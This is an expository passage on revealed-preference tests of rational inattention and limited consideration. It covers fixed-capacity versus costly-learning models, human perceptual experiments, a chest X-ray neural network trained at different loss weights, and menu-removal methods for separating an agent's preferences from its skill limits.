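The fixed-capacity model and the costly-learning model both describe an agent that gathers information about the state and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In the fixed-capacity model, the agent has the same set of ways to gather information whatever the rewards are. For example, Christopher Sims's 2003 model of rational inattention limits how much information, measured in bits, can pass from the state to the choice. In the costly-learning model, each way of gathering information has a hidden cost, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward minus that cost.

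A fixed set of ways to learn is a special case of hidden learning costs. If every way of learning inside the set costs nothing and every way outside it has an infinite cost, the costly-learning agent behaves exactly like the fixed-capacity one. Any choices that fit the fixed-capacity model therefore also fit the costly-learning model, but some choices fit only the costly-learning model.

To state the tests, let Pᵢ(a, s) be the proportion of trials in decision problem *i* in which the agent takes action *a* and the state is *s*. Let uᵢ(a, s) be the reward for that combination. Both models require a condition called no improving action switches. For every action *a* that the agent takes and every alternative *b*,

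Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) uᵢ(a, s) ≥ Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) uᵢ(b, s).

In the ball experiment, this means that people couldn't have done better by saying "51" every time they said "49", or the reverse. They pass at a reward of 5 because one answer was right in 0.37 of all guesses and wrong in 0.20, and the other was right in 0.30 and wrong in 0.13. The condition only covers changing every instance of an answer because the observer doesn't know what impression lay behind each guess. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin proved in 2015 that choices satisfy the condition exactly when they are the best use of some private information. An agent that fails could do better by always replacing one choice with another, so a lack of information can't explain its error.

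The other two conditions compare problems. Define V(i, j) as the most the agent could earn in problem *i* with the information it used in problem *j*:

V(i, j) = Σ_b max_a Σₛ Pⱼ(b, s) uᵢ(a, s).

The formula treats each action *b* from problem *j* as a signal and finds the best response to it under the rewards of problem *i*. If the agent passes the action-switch condition, V(i, i) equals what the agent earned in problem *i*.

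The fixed-capacity test, called no improving switches, requires the agent's earnings in problem *i* to be at least V(i, j) for every pair of problems, including *i* paired with itself. Caplin and colleagues prove that choices fit the fixed-capacity model if and only if they pass. The condition is necessary because any information the agent used in one problem must be in the fixed set, and so was available in the others. It is sufficient because, if the choices pass, a fixed set containing only the information they reveal in each problem explains them. The agent may have known more than its choices reveal, but then V(i, j) understates what it could have earned, so a failure still rules out the model.

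The costly-learning test is called no improving attention cycles. Caplin and Dean devised it in their 2015 paper. For any sequence of problems 1, 2, …, J, it requires

V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) + … + V(J, J) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 3) + … + V(J, 1).

Moving the information the agent uses in each problem to the next problem in a loop must not raise the total reward. The hidden costs cancel in this comparison because the agent uses the same ways of learning before and after, only on different problems. The observer can therefore test for costs without knowing what they are.

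### The rewards of 5 and 40

At a reward of 5, people guessed correctly about 67% of the time, earning about 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 points per guess. If they had gathered information as they did at a reward of 40, they would have been right about 71% of the time and earned about 0.71 × 5 = 3.55 points. The fixed-capacity model fails because people were evidently able to learn enough to earn the extra 0.2 points per guess, but didn't at the lower reward.

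At a reward of 40, people earned about 28.4 points. They would have earned 26.8, or 1.6 less, with the information they used in the 5-point problem. Exchanging the information between the two problems gains 0.2 points and loses 1.6, so the total falls, and the choices are consistent with the costly-learning model. The hidden cost of being right 71% of the time instead of 67% must be at least 0.2 points, or people would have done it for a reward of 5. It must be at most 1.6, or they wouldn't have done it for 40.

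When the agent only has to guess a state and the experimenter varies only the reward for being right, the tests become simple. V(i, j) is the reward in problem *i* times the accuracy in problem *j*, so exchanging information between two problems lowers the total, or leaves it unchanged, as long as

(rewardᵢ − rewardⱼ) × (accuracyᵢ − accuracyⱼ) ≥ 0.

The fixed-capacity model predicts exactly the same accuracy at every reward, while the costly-learning model predicts only that accuracy never falls as the reward rises.

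The conditions have the same structure as the theory of budgets. The costly-learning model requires a cost K for each problem such that

Kᵢ − Kⱼ ≤ V(i, i) − V(i, j)

for every pair. These are Afriat's inequalities with each cost, sign reversed, in the place of a utility number and every λ equal to 1. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) sets out this correspondence in detail. Because λ can't vary, the sizes of the gains and losses matter. GARP only asks which way each comparison points.

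### Which human tasks fail

Caplin and colleagues applied the tests to five perceptual tasks from earlier experiments. They also computed an efficiency score similar to the CCEI, which measures how close budget choices come to being consistent. The score is the largest fraction *e* for which people always earned at least *e* times what the best switch would have given them. A score of 1 means that the fixed-capacity model fits exactly.

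| Task | Efficiency score | Fixed capacity: p-value | Costly learning, at the estimated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 balls red? | 0.89 | below 0.01 | Passes |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 0.98 | 0.38 | Passes |
| Which shape is more common? | 0.91 | below 0.01 | Fails |
| How many dots, from 38 to 42? | 0.67 | below 0.01 | Passes |
| What is the angle, from 35 to 55 degrees? | 0.96 | 0.54 | Fails |

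People's choices clearly violated the fixed-capacity model when they judged balls, shapes and dots. The effect was largest in counting dots, as one would expect when a patient person can simply count them. When rewards were in the lowest quarter, people earned only two thirds of what they would have earned with the information they gathered when rewards were in the highest quarter. In the shape task, people looked at 24 polygons and said whether seven-sided or nine-sided ones were more common. Caplin and colleagues rejected the fixed-capacity model at all four levels of difficulty in this task.

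Pooling people's answers can't alone explain these failures, because each person faced the whole range of rewards. If nobody's accuracy had changed with the reward, the average wouldn't have changed either.

Judging an angle is different, because looking longer hardly helps and nobody can check the answer by counting. Accuracy barely changed with the reward, and the data don't reject the fixed-capacity model. (For the separate groups playing for $10 and $20, the paper gives p-values of 0.45 and 0.72 in one place and 0.53 and 0.86 in another, but none is close to significance.) The data from the equations task don't reject the model either, but that task is a weaker test because it had only two reward levels and people were already right more than 80% of the time at the lower one, which left little room to improve.

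Passing the test doesn't prove that a limit is fixed. Caplin and colleagues point out that people might have reached the edge of their perception even for small rewards, or they might have done better for more money. A much larger prize might separate the two explanations. To call an option infeasible, an observer therefore has to show that the agent still misses it when the reward is as large as it would be in any situation that matters.

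The failures of the costly-learning test in the table are less serious than they look. The shape task fails partly because accuracy fell from about 69% to 68% as the reward rose from 16 to 32 points, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

### The chest X-ray experiment

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied the same tests to CheXNeXt, a neural network that scores chest X-rays between 0 and 1 for the presence of various diseases. They trained it only to detect pneumonia, using a public collection of 112,120 images, 1.27% of which are labeled as pneumonia. The labels are synthetic, and the researchers treated them as correct.

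Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its scores are on labelled images. The loss is therefore a reward with the sign reversed, and the experimenters know it because they choose it. In this experiment, an image with score *a* contributed

−β ln a if its label was pneumonia, and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) if it wasn't.

The class weight β sets how much each kind of error counts. At β = 0.99, roughly the value that CheXNeXt's developers had used in an earlier version, a wrong score for a patient with pneumonia adds 99 times as much to the loss as an equally wrong score for a patient without it. Caplin and colleagues trained networks at weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 and kept the network design, images and training procedure the same. They report about 400 runs per weight, each taking roughly 90 minutes, although their appendix gives the number as 480. For each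 image, they averaged the scores of networks that hadn't seen it in training, to cancel most of the random variation between runs.

They first checked the action-switch condition, which they call loss calibration. If a network's evidence implies a probability γ of pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected loss is

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

At β = 0.5, this is γ itself. At β = 0.99, an image with an average chance of pneumonia, 1.27%, should get a score of 0.56. That score is correct for this loss function, but a doctor who read it as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten equal groups by score and compared the pneumonia rate in each group with the formula. Their graph shows a close match at every weight, but they don't report a formal test. They think averaging probably helped, since single networks of this type are often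 overconfident and might well have failed.

The match also supports treating the loss function as the goal. When the weight changed, the scores changed in the way the new loss function rewards, which would be unlikely if training had optimized something else.

To compare weights, Caplin and colleagues inverted the formula to recover the probability γ for each image from networks trained at one weight. They then calculated the loss that the best scores for those probabilities would give at another weight. The table shows the results, multiplied by 100.

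| Weight in the loss function | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If training always found the best network in one fixed set, each row would have its lowest loss in the column with the same weight. This holds only for 0.7. At 0.9 and 0.99, the networks trained at 0.7 have lower loss than those trained at the matching weight. Caplin and colleagues rejected the fixed-capacity model with p = 0.001, after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons.

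So a hospital that cares 99 times as much about missed cases as about false alarms may do better to train with a lower weight on missed cases and convert the scores afterwards. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) draw this lesson in the working-paper version of the study. They call it a folk theory that a program learns as well as it can for whatever loss function it is given.

The costly-learning model fits the estimated losses. Losses and costs here are in units of 0.00001. At a weight of 0.7, using the information from training at 0.9 raises the loss by 2.548, and at a weight of 0.9, using the information from training at 0.7 lowers it by 2.529. Exchanging the two therefore raises the total loss by 0.019, and every other cycle raises it by more than 5. Under this model, the hidden cost of training must be between 2.529 and 2.548 higher at 0.7 than at 0.9, and between 4.463 and 9.938 higher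 at 0.9 than at 0.99.

Those costs parallel the ball experiment. Most of the images show no pneumonia, so raising β, the weight on pneumonia, lowers the average weight per image, from about 0.31 when β is 0.7 to about 0.02 when β is 0.99. The training procedure acts as if learning more were worthwhile when more is at stake. Caplin and colleagues call these costs pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to electricity, time or any other resource the program uses. The working paper suggests they might arise because many training programs stop or slow down depending on how the loss is changing, so changing the loss function can also change how much the network learns.

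### What a failure of both models would look like

The costly-learning model can fail too. Caplin and colleagues give a hypothetical case with two loss functions, here called A and B.

| Loss function | Trained with A | Trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |

The network trained with B has a lower loss on A than the network trained with A, so the fixed-capacity model fails. A hidden penalty could explain why training with A didn't find the better network, but only if that network's penalty is at least 1 higher. Training with B produced that network even though it reduced the loss on B by only 0.5, which is less than the extra penalty. No penalty explains both results, and exchanging the two networks would cut the total loss from 1.5 to 1.

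Only one of the two switches is an improvement on its own, so a test that uses only the direction of each change, such as GARP, would not detect a contradiction. The data fail because the gain from one switch is larger than the loss from the other.

### How much the X-ray result shows

The networks differ little. At a weight of 0.99, switching to the networks trained at 0.7 would reduce the loss by less than 0.4%, and at a weight of 0.9 by less than 0.1%. These percentages somewhat understate the effect, because most of the loss reflects how hard the task is. At a weight of 0.99, a program that ignored the images and gave every patient the same well-chosen score would have a loss of about 1.540 on the scale of the table. Examining the images reduced this by 0.170, to 1.370, and switching to the networks trained at 0.7 would reduce it by another 0.005, about 3% as much. That is enough to reject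 a model that predicts no improvement, but it hardly shows that the fixed-capacity model is a bad approximation.

The p-value also doesn't account for whatever randomness in training remained after the averaging. Caplin and colleagues calculated it by drawing 10,000 random samples from the averaged predictions, which accounts for chance in which images the collection contains.

The evidence for the costly-learning model is weaker than the evidence against fixed capacity. The estimated losses satisfy the model's condition, so Caplin and colleagues could not have rejected the model at any significance level. But only 53% of their random samples satisfy the condition exactly, because it holds by only 0.019 between the weights of 0.7 and 0.9. A slightly different set of images could have produced losses that violate it.

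Caplin and colleagues defend the test's power by observing that the data would have failed if the networks had been matched to the loss functions in any other order. But this must be true whenever the data pass with a positive margin. The actual matching then has a lower total loss than any other, so every other matching can be improved and would fail. With three weights there are six possible matchings, so a random one would have had a one in six chance of passing.

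The pattern may also have an ordinary statistical explanation. The roughly 1,400 pneumonia images carry about 56% of the total weight at a weight of 0.99, but only about 3% at 0.7. A network that learns mostly from so few examples may learn less that carries over to new patients, whatever its learning costs. The costly-learning model can still describe the result, since it requires only that the program behave as if it had costs, but those costs would then summarize how training went wrong rather than something the program weighed.

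The chooser in this experiment is a training procedure, not a deployed agent. The networks trained at 0.7 show that the procedure could have produced better networks from the same design and data, but they don't show what the network trained at 0.99 could do with the next patient. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary the rewards a finished agent faces and see whether its accuracy changes.

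### When the goal is also unknown

These tests depend on knowing the reward. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied the action-switch and attention-cycle conditions without knowing it. They studied 200 networks of five designs that sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and dogs. Each network has its own unknown utility function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of true class and chosen label, and all the networks share one unknown cost of learning. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy found utilities and costs that satisfy both conditions.

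They were certain to find utilities that fit the data, just as an indifferent shopper fits any list of purchases. Suppose every network has a utility of 0.5 whatever the picture shows and whatever label it gives, and all ways of learning cost the same. Then no change of label or exchange of information is an improvement, so both conditions hold with equality for any data, even the output of networks that choose labels at random.

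Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report that their networks satisfy the conditions by a large margin, and a constant utility has no margin. But a utility function that does care about accuracy can also be built for any data. Take one label that a network gives, such as "cat", and let g(s) be the proportion of the pictures with that label that really belong to class *s*. Give the network a utility of 2g(s) − Σg² for saying "cat" when the true class is *s*, where Σg² is the sum of the squares of the ten proportions, and do the same for its other labels. This is a standard way of rewarding forecasts, and a forecaster earns most on average by stating the true probabilities. Let the cost of a network's information be the average of Σg² over its labels. Each network's expected utility then exactly equals the cost of its own information, and no other network's information would earn it more than that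 information costs. (Shifting and shrinking all the numbers brings them between 0 and 1.)

This works for any set of networks, good or bad, and leaves a positive margin whenever their labels carry different information. The size of the margin is therefore informative only when compared with the margin that arbitrary classifiers would give.

More seriously, this approach can mistake a difference in skill for a difference in preference. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's main comparisons use networks at different stages of training. Their model has a single cost function for all of them, so it has to explain a half-trained network's mistakes by giving it a utility function that places less value on classifying the image correctly. The fitted model may still be useful, since it predicted the accuracy of networks under new training conditions with more than 94% accuracy, but that doesn't show that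 the utilities are preferences. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies the same two conditions to language models and likewise estimates a set of possible utilities, which includes a constant utility unless something else rules it out.

An observer can still learn something about an unknown utility function if it stays the same from one problem to the next. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely states and three prizes. A person can bet on either state, winning the good prize if right and the bad prize if wrong, or take a safe medium prize. The good prize has a value of 1, the bad prize 0 and the medium prize *m*. This scale assumes that the person isn't indifferent between the good and bad prizes.

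When only the two bets are available, the person takes each half the time and is right 80% of the time. When the safe prize is available too, the person takes it half the time, bets on state 1 a quarter of the time and is always right, and bets on state 2 a quarter of the time and is right 80% of the time. When the person takes the safe prize, state 2 has a probability of 0.6, so a bet on it would be worth 0.6 and *m* must be at least 0.6. The person passes up the safe prize to bet on state 2 when its probability is 0.8, so *m* can be at most 0.8.

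Assuming a fixed capacity narrows this range, but allowing for hidden costs of learning doesn't. The information from the problem with two bets would have earned the person 0.8 in the problem with three options. The person's actual choices there were worth 0.45 + 0.5*m*, which is at least 0.8 only if *m* is 0.7 or more. If the observer assumes that the person had exactly the same information both times, the range shrinks to a single value. The person bets on state 2 half the time without the safe prize and only a quarter of the time with it, but when they make that bet, state 2 has a probability of 0.8 in both cases. They must therefore have sometimes held that same belief when they took the safe prize. Choosing the safe prize sometimes and the bet at other times with the same belief makes sense only if the two are equally good, so *m* is 0.8.

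## Changing the menu when the skill limit is hidden

An experimenter who doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can reach may still control which objects are available. If the agent ends up with X in 80% of trials and Y in 20%, the experimenter can often find out which it prefers by removing one object at a time.

In 1977 the econometrician Charles Manski set out the problem in a form that economists still use. An analyst sees what a person chose but often not the set they chose from, so the probability of choosing option *a* is a sum over every set C that they might have faced:

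P(a) = Σ_C P(C) × P(a | C).

The rate at which an agent chooses an object is a sum over the sets of objects it might have been able to take. Each term multiplies the probability that the agent could take exactly that set by the probability that it would choose the object from that set, and the data contain only the sum. If an agent takes X rather than Y in 80% of trials, it may always be able to take either object and favour X in 80% of trials. It may instead be able to take only X in 80% of trials and only Y in the rest, whatever it prefers. Changing the menu helps distinguish these explanations because it changes which sets are possible.

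### Taking one object away

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic choice and consideration sets*, give each option *a* a fixed probability γ(a) of being available to the chooser, independently of the others. The chooser takes the best available option, or nothing if none is available. An option is therefore chosen when it is available and every better one is not:

p(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b)),

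where A is the menu and the product covers every *b* in A that the chooser prefers to *a*. Manzini and Mariotti had attention in mind, so γ(a) is the chance that a shopper notices a product. Marketing researchers call the options that a shopper notices the consideration set, the part of the menu from which the chooser in fact picks. The formula works just as well if γ(a) is the chance that an agent has the skill to get *a* on a given trial.

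Only two versions of this model fit the puzzle. The agent always ends up with something, so (1 − γ(X)) × (1 − γ(Y)) must be zero and at least one object must always be within reach. If that object is X, the agent can't prefer X, or it would never take Y. It must prefer Y and reach it 20% of the time. If the object is Y, the same reasoning shows that the agent prefers X and reaches it 80% of the time. (Manzini and Mariotti require every γ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so an object that is always within reach is a limiting case of their model.)

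The two versions predict different results when the experimenter removes an object. The table also includes two explanations from outside the model.

| Explanation | Both on offer | Only Y on offer | Only X on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Y, reaches it 20% of the time; X always within reach | X 80%, Y 20% | Y 20%, nothing 80% | X 100% |
| Prefers X, reaches it 80% of the time; Y always within reach | X 80%, Y 20% | Y 100% | X 80%, nothing 20% |
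| Both always within reach; its taste varies or it slips | X 80%, Y 20% | Y 100% | X 100% |
| Exactly one within reach on each trial | X 80%, Y 20% | Y 20%, nothing 80% | X 80%, nothing 20% |

If the agent prefers Y but usually can't get it, it already takes Y whenever it can, so removing X leaves Y at 20%. If it prefers X, it was passing over Y whenever it could get X, so removing X raises Y to 100%. Removing Y instead raises X to 100% if the agent prefers Y and leaves X at 80% if it prefers X. In general, removing an option makes the agent choose less preferred options more often but doesn't change how often it chooses more preferred ones.

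The experiment needs few trials. If the agent could reach Y only 20% of the time, its chance of reaching Y in five out of five trials without X would be about 3 in 10,000.

Removing each object in turn helps because removing only one can leave two explanations open. If Y's share rises to 100% when X is gone, the agent may prefer X but sometimes fail to reach it, or it may be able to reach both at any time and choose X more often. Putting X back and removing Y distinguishes these, because X's share should rise only in the second case. In the model, only one of any two options affects the other's share when removed, so a record in which both shares rise, or neither does, counts against the model.

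With a third object, the experimenter can also check whether γ depends on the menu. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, X has a γ of 0.8, and Y is always within reach. Removing X should multiply Y's share by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, whatever else is on the menu. If the menu also includes an object Z that the agent likes best and reaches half the time, the shares are Z 50%, X 40% and Y 10%, and removing X should raise Y's share to 50%.

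How often an agent picks something is a poor guide to its preferences in this model. Say an agent likes A best, then C, then B, and can reach them 40%, 50% and 90% of the time. Offered A and B, it gets B in 54% of trials and A in 40%. When C is added, it still gets A in 40% but B in only 27%. B is now chosen less often than A, though the agent's ranking and skill haven't changed.

An experimenter can also measure skill from failures alone. If p₀ is the probability that the agent ends up with nothing, then

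γ(A) = 1 − √( p₀(A,B) × p₀(A,C) / p₀(B,C) ).

In the example, the failure rates are 6%, 30% and 5%, so the square root is 0.6 and γ(A) is 0.4. This doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences or offering A by itself.

Manzini and Mariotti proved that choice data generated by the model uniquely determine the ranking and every γ. The result depends heavily on assuming that each γ is the same on every menu. In their 2012 working paper, they show that if the γs can vary freely from menu to menu, the model fits any choices.

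### Abilities that come and go together

Independence is a strong assumption about skill. A robot with a weak battery may be unable to reach either of two high shelves, and an agent that has misread its instructions may fail at everything on the menu. Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, allow the availability of options to be correlated. They give every set of options, including the empty one, a weight π. From menu A, the chance that exactly the options in B are available is

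π(B) / Σ π(C), summed over every set C inside A.

The simple removal rule can fail here. Suppose the agent prefers Y, and the sets of objects it may be able to get have invented weights of 2 for nothing, 6 for X alone, 1 for Y alone and 1 for both. Offered both objects, it gets X in 60% of trials, Y in 20% and nothing in 20%. Removing X leaves only nothing and Y alone as possible sets, with weights 2 and 1, so Y rises to 33%. An observer using the simple rule would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers X.

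Comparing how often the agent gets each object with how often it gets nothing correctly identifies the object it prefers. When the experimenter removes X, the odds of Y against nothing fall from 1 to 0.5. The odds of X against nothing are 3 whether or not Y is there. In this model, the odds of an option against nothing are the total weight of the sets in which it is the best option, divided by the weight of the empty set. Removing X deletes the set containing both objects, from which the agent chose Y, but removing Y deletes no set from which it chose X. The preferred object is therefore the one whose odds fall, here Y. This method works only if the agent sometimes fails. In the X/Y puzzle, the agent never ends up with nothing, so the empty set has no weight. After either removal, the agent would get the remaining object 100% of the time, whichever object it prefers.

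In a supplement to the paper, Brady and Rehbeck discuss a different formula. It first draws a random set of options the chooser could take, out of all possible options, and then removes those not on the menu. They prefer their own formula, partly because it fits a shopper who looks at the menu before deciding what to consider, and partly because the weights are harder to identify under the alternative.

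The alternative formula seems to describe skill better, because an agent's strength or training exists before anyone shows it a menu, and taking X away wouldn't ordinarily change how often it can reach Y. Under this formula, the simple removal rule also works however the agent's abilities to reach X and Y are correlated, as long as it can sometimes reach both on the same trial. If the agent prefers X, removing X raises Y's share by exactly the proportion of trials in which it could reach both. If it prefers Y, removing X changes nothing. When the agent can never reach both on the same trial, as in the last row of the table, neither removal has any effect. That agent has never had a choice between X and Y, so its record contains no evidence about which it prefers.

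### When removing a rejected option changes the choice

A weaker assumption than either formula is that removing an option the chooser didn't consider doesn't change what else they consider. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) call a pattern of consideration with this property an attention filter. For skill, this means that removing an option the agent couldn't reach doesn't affect its ability to reach the rest.

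Suppose an agent picks X from a menu, then picks something else after the experimenter removes another option, Y. If removing an option the agent wasn't considering makes no difference, the agent must have been considering Y when it picked X, so it prefers X to Y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the choices reveal only these preferences and the ones that follow by transitivity. They also prove that choices fit the model exactly when the inferred preferences contain no cycle.

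In one example, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a customer visits only the first. She prefers product A to B, B to C, and C to D. B and D come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The shop always puts C and D in the first aisle if it has them, and puts A there only if there is space left after placing everything else. With all four in stock, the customer sees C and D and buys C. When D sells out, B moves into the first aisle and she buys B. When C sells out too, A moves in and she buys A.

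The method recovers this customer's preference for B over D, even though she never buys B when D is in stock and buys D when they are the only two products. Her choice changed from C to B when D sold out, so she prefers C to D, and it changed from B to A when C sold out, so she prefers B to C. She doesn't notice B when D is in stock, so an observer who assumes that she sees every product will wrongly conclude that she prefers D to B.

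Orderly choices allow few inferences. A chooser who satisfies the weak axiom may be considering every option or only the one it picks, and Masatlioglu and colleagues can't tell which. Disorderly choices may also leave part of the ranking unknown. Suppose that a chooser picks X from X, Y and Z, and from pairs it picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. It may like Z best and overlook it whenever Y is there. Or it may like X best, then Y, then Z, and overlook X only when choosing between X and Z. Both accounts rank X above Y, but the choices don't determine where Z ranks.

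A good fit doesn't show that limited attention or skill caused the choices, because other theories can predict the same ones. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many existing models of choice, including some that explain choices differently, are special cases of choice with an attention filter.

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that a chooser makes the same choice every time it faces the same menu. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) allows the consideration set to vary at random. The only assumption is that the probability of considering exactly the options in some set T doesn't fall when an option outside T leaves the menu. Under this assumption, if removing *b* makes the chooser less likely to pick *a*, the chooser prefers *a* to *b*, because the drop can occur only if the chooser sometimes picked *a* while considering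 *b*.

Their search-engine example shows how assuming more than this can mislead an observer. A shopper likes product *c* best, then *a*, then *b*, but sees only some of them, depending on which device and search engine she uses. With all three for sale, she buys *a* 50% of the time, *c* 35% and *b* 15%. Without *b*, she buys *a* only 15% of the time. These choices fit Brady and Rehbeck's model perfectly, but that model implies that she likes *a* best, then *b*, then *c*, which puts her favourite last. The weaker assumption implies only that she prefers *a* to *b*, which is correct.

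In the first two rows of the table, neither object's share falls when the other is removed, so an observer can't use Cattaneo and colleagues' more cautious assumption to infer whether the agent prefers X or Y. In the first row, Y stays at 20% without X, and X rises to 100% without Y. The agent could still prefer X if it never had both within reach on the same trial and removing Y made X easier to get. Manzini and Mariotti rule this out by fixing γ, whereas Cattaneo and colleagues allow it. An experimenter who wants to solve the puzzle by removing objects therefore needs reason to think that the agent's skill with each object doesn't depend on whether the other is there.

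All of these models assume a single preference, which is reasonable for repeated trials with one agent but not for records pooled across many agents. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) extends the approach of Cattaneo and colleagues to groups whose members have different preferences, and assumes that the mixture of preferences is the same for every menu. Either this assumption or the one from Cattaneo and colleagues can fit any choices by itself, so only the two together can be tested.

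### Bounds on what the agents prefer

Sometimes the experimenter can't change the menu but knows something about how often agents have a real choice. In an insurance study that assumed a minimum number of available options, Barseghyan and colleagues show that a chooser with at least *k* of *n* options available always picks one of its *n* − *k* + 1 favourites. With five options and at least three available, the choice is one of the top three. They report that the choices of most of the insured households could be explained only by shortened lists, because some made choices that would have been suboptimal from the full list and some violated the law of demand, by which people buy less of something when its price rises.

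With only two objects, assuming that at least one is always within reach doesn't help, and assuming that both are means assuming there is no skill limit. But a limit on how often the agent lacks a choice can settle the X/Y puzzle without removing either object from the menu. If the agent always prefers Y, it took X only when Y was out of reach, so it had no choice in at least 80% of trials. An experimenter who knows that both objects are within reach more than 20% of the time can rule out that preference.

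Epstein and Patel (2026), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, generalize this to analysts with partial knowledge of what agents could choose. In one version, the analyst has a best guess about what each agent could choose and allows it to be wrong in any way for a proportion ε of cases. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 agents took X and 200 took Y, and that the best guess is that every agent could take either. At most a proportion ε of the agents that prefer Y could have taken X because Y was out of reach, and at most a proportion ε of those that prefer X could have taken Y because X was out of reach. Together, these limits bound the share of agents that prefer Y.

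| ε | Smallest share that prefers Y | Largest share that prefers Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

The upper limit is 0.2/(1 − ε), which is below one half when ε is less than 0.6. An analyst can therefore be quite unsure about the agents' skills and still conclude that most agents prefer X.

The calculation allows agents that prefer Y to have different skills from agents that prefer X, which matters when agents practise what they like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) also studies menus that depend on people's preferences. It derives the tightest possible bounds for a single market, and shows that data from several markets can give exact answers instead if the markets differ in their mix of preferences but share one rule for assigning menus. For AI agents, the equivalent might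 be several groups with different mixtures of goals, where the same goal always leads to the same skills. That would be hard to confirm if the groups also differed in how much training they had.

### An agent that misreads the menu

In the model of Kops and Tsakas, an AI agent may misread the menu, but any option it perceives on one menu it also perceives on every larger menu that contains that one. Choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy a condition called no shifted cycles. In the simplest case, if the agent picks Y from one menu and X from a larger menu that contains it, then no other pair of nested menus can have the agent picking X from the smaller and Y from the larger. The condition also excludes longer cycles of the same kind.

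The smaller menu in each pair serves as evidence that the agent noticed the option it passed over in the larger one. The cycle is called "shifted" because it runs through these pairs of menus rather than single choices.

An invented record shows how the agent's choices can fail to determine where a third option ranks in its preferences, as in the three-option example by Kops and Tsakas.

| Menu | X | Y | Z | X, Y | X, Z | Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
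|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | X | Y | Y | X | X | Y | X |

The agent picks Y when only Y is on offer and X when both are, so it prefers X to Y. It never picks Z, and even when Z is the only option it returns with Y. It may like Z least, or it may like Z best and never recognise it. A person who wants X most, Y next and Z last would be happy with every pick in the table except the one from Z alone. Yet their agent might always bring Z if it learned to recognise it.

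Kops and Tsakas call their stronger assumption double monotonicity. Under it, an agent's choices determine both its ranking and how it reads each menu. They prove that the worst such an agent can do is mix up the labels. Suppose it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but mistakes X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X. Offered X and Y, it thinks it sees Y and Z, and picks Y. Offered Y and Z, it thinks it sees Z and X, and picks X, which isn't on offer. An observer could make little sense of these choices, but offering each object alone exposes the mix-up, because the agent picks Y when offered only X, Z when offered only Y, and X when offered only Z. Once the observer knows which label the agent gives each object, its choices from pairs reveal the whole ranking.

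Double monotonicity is the wrong assumption for a skill limit. An agent that can't reach Y loses an option, whereas an agent that only swaps labels still has as many options as the real menu.

The basic assumption also implies that an agent who always picks something really on the menu never overlooks an option. Offered only X, the agent must pick X, so X belongs to its version of that menu and, by the assumption, to its version of every larger menu containing X. The same is true of every other object. Kops and Tsakas show that the agent's choices then satisfy the weak axiom and reveal its full ranking. An agent like the chess novice, who may miss among thirty moves one he would find between two, doesn't meet the assumption. Without it, Kops and Tsakas prove, choices that always come from the menu reveal nothing about preferences. Their model also has no randomness, so it can't describe an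 80/20 split, and they leave random choice to future work.

### When one object gets in the way of another

A shopper who overlooks a product can usually still reach it, but one physical or mental task often interferes with another. Suppose an agent prefers Y, which sits on a shelf, to X, which arrives on a trolley. The trolley arrives in 80% of trials and then blocks the shelf. With both on offer, the agent gets X in 80% of trials and Y in the other 20%. Without X there is no trolley, so it gets Y every time. Without Y, it gets X in the 80% of trials when the trolley arrives.

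These are the same results as in the second row of the first table, where the agent prefers X. No combination of removals can distinguish the two cases, because the agent gets Y more often without X in both, either because it no longer passes Y over for X or because Y is no longer blocked. The experimenter needs to make a different change, such as sending the trolley empty. If the agent then takes Y every time, it had been passing Y over for X. If it still gets Y only 20% of the time, the trolley was blocking it.

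The method of Masatlioglu and colleagues works for some kinds of blocking, as the supermarket example shows, but only if the agent can choose the blocking item itself. Suppose a robot prefers a crate to a ball and the ball to a box. The crate is too heavy for it to lift and hides the ball, so it takes the box. When the experimenter removes the crate, the robot takes the ball. The method's rule then implies that the robot prefers the box to the crate, which is false. The rule assumes an attention filter, under which removing an item that was never an option leaves the other options unchanged, but removing the crate made the ball available. The assumption of Cattaneo and colleagues fails in the same way.

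Objects can also compete for time or memory. An agent reading a long list may understand each entry less well, and in a task with several steps, going after one object may use up the time needed for another. In these cases the chance of reaching each option falls as the menu grows. The experimenter can estimate this effect by adding items the agent has no reason to want and measuring any drop in how often it gets the others.

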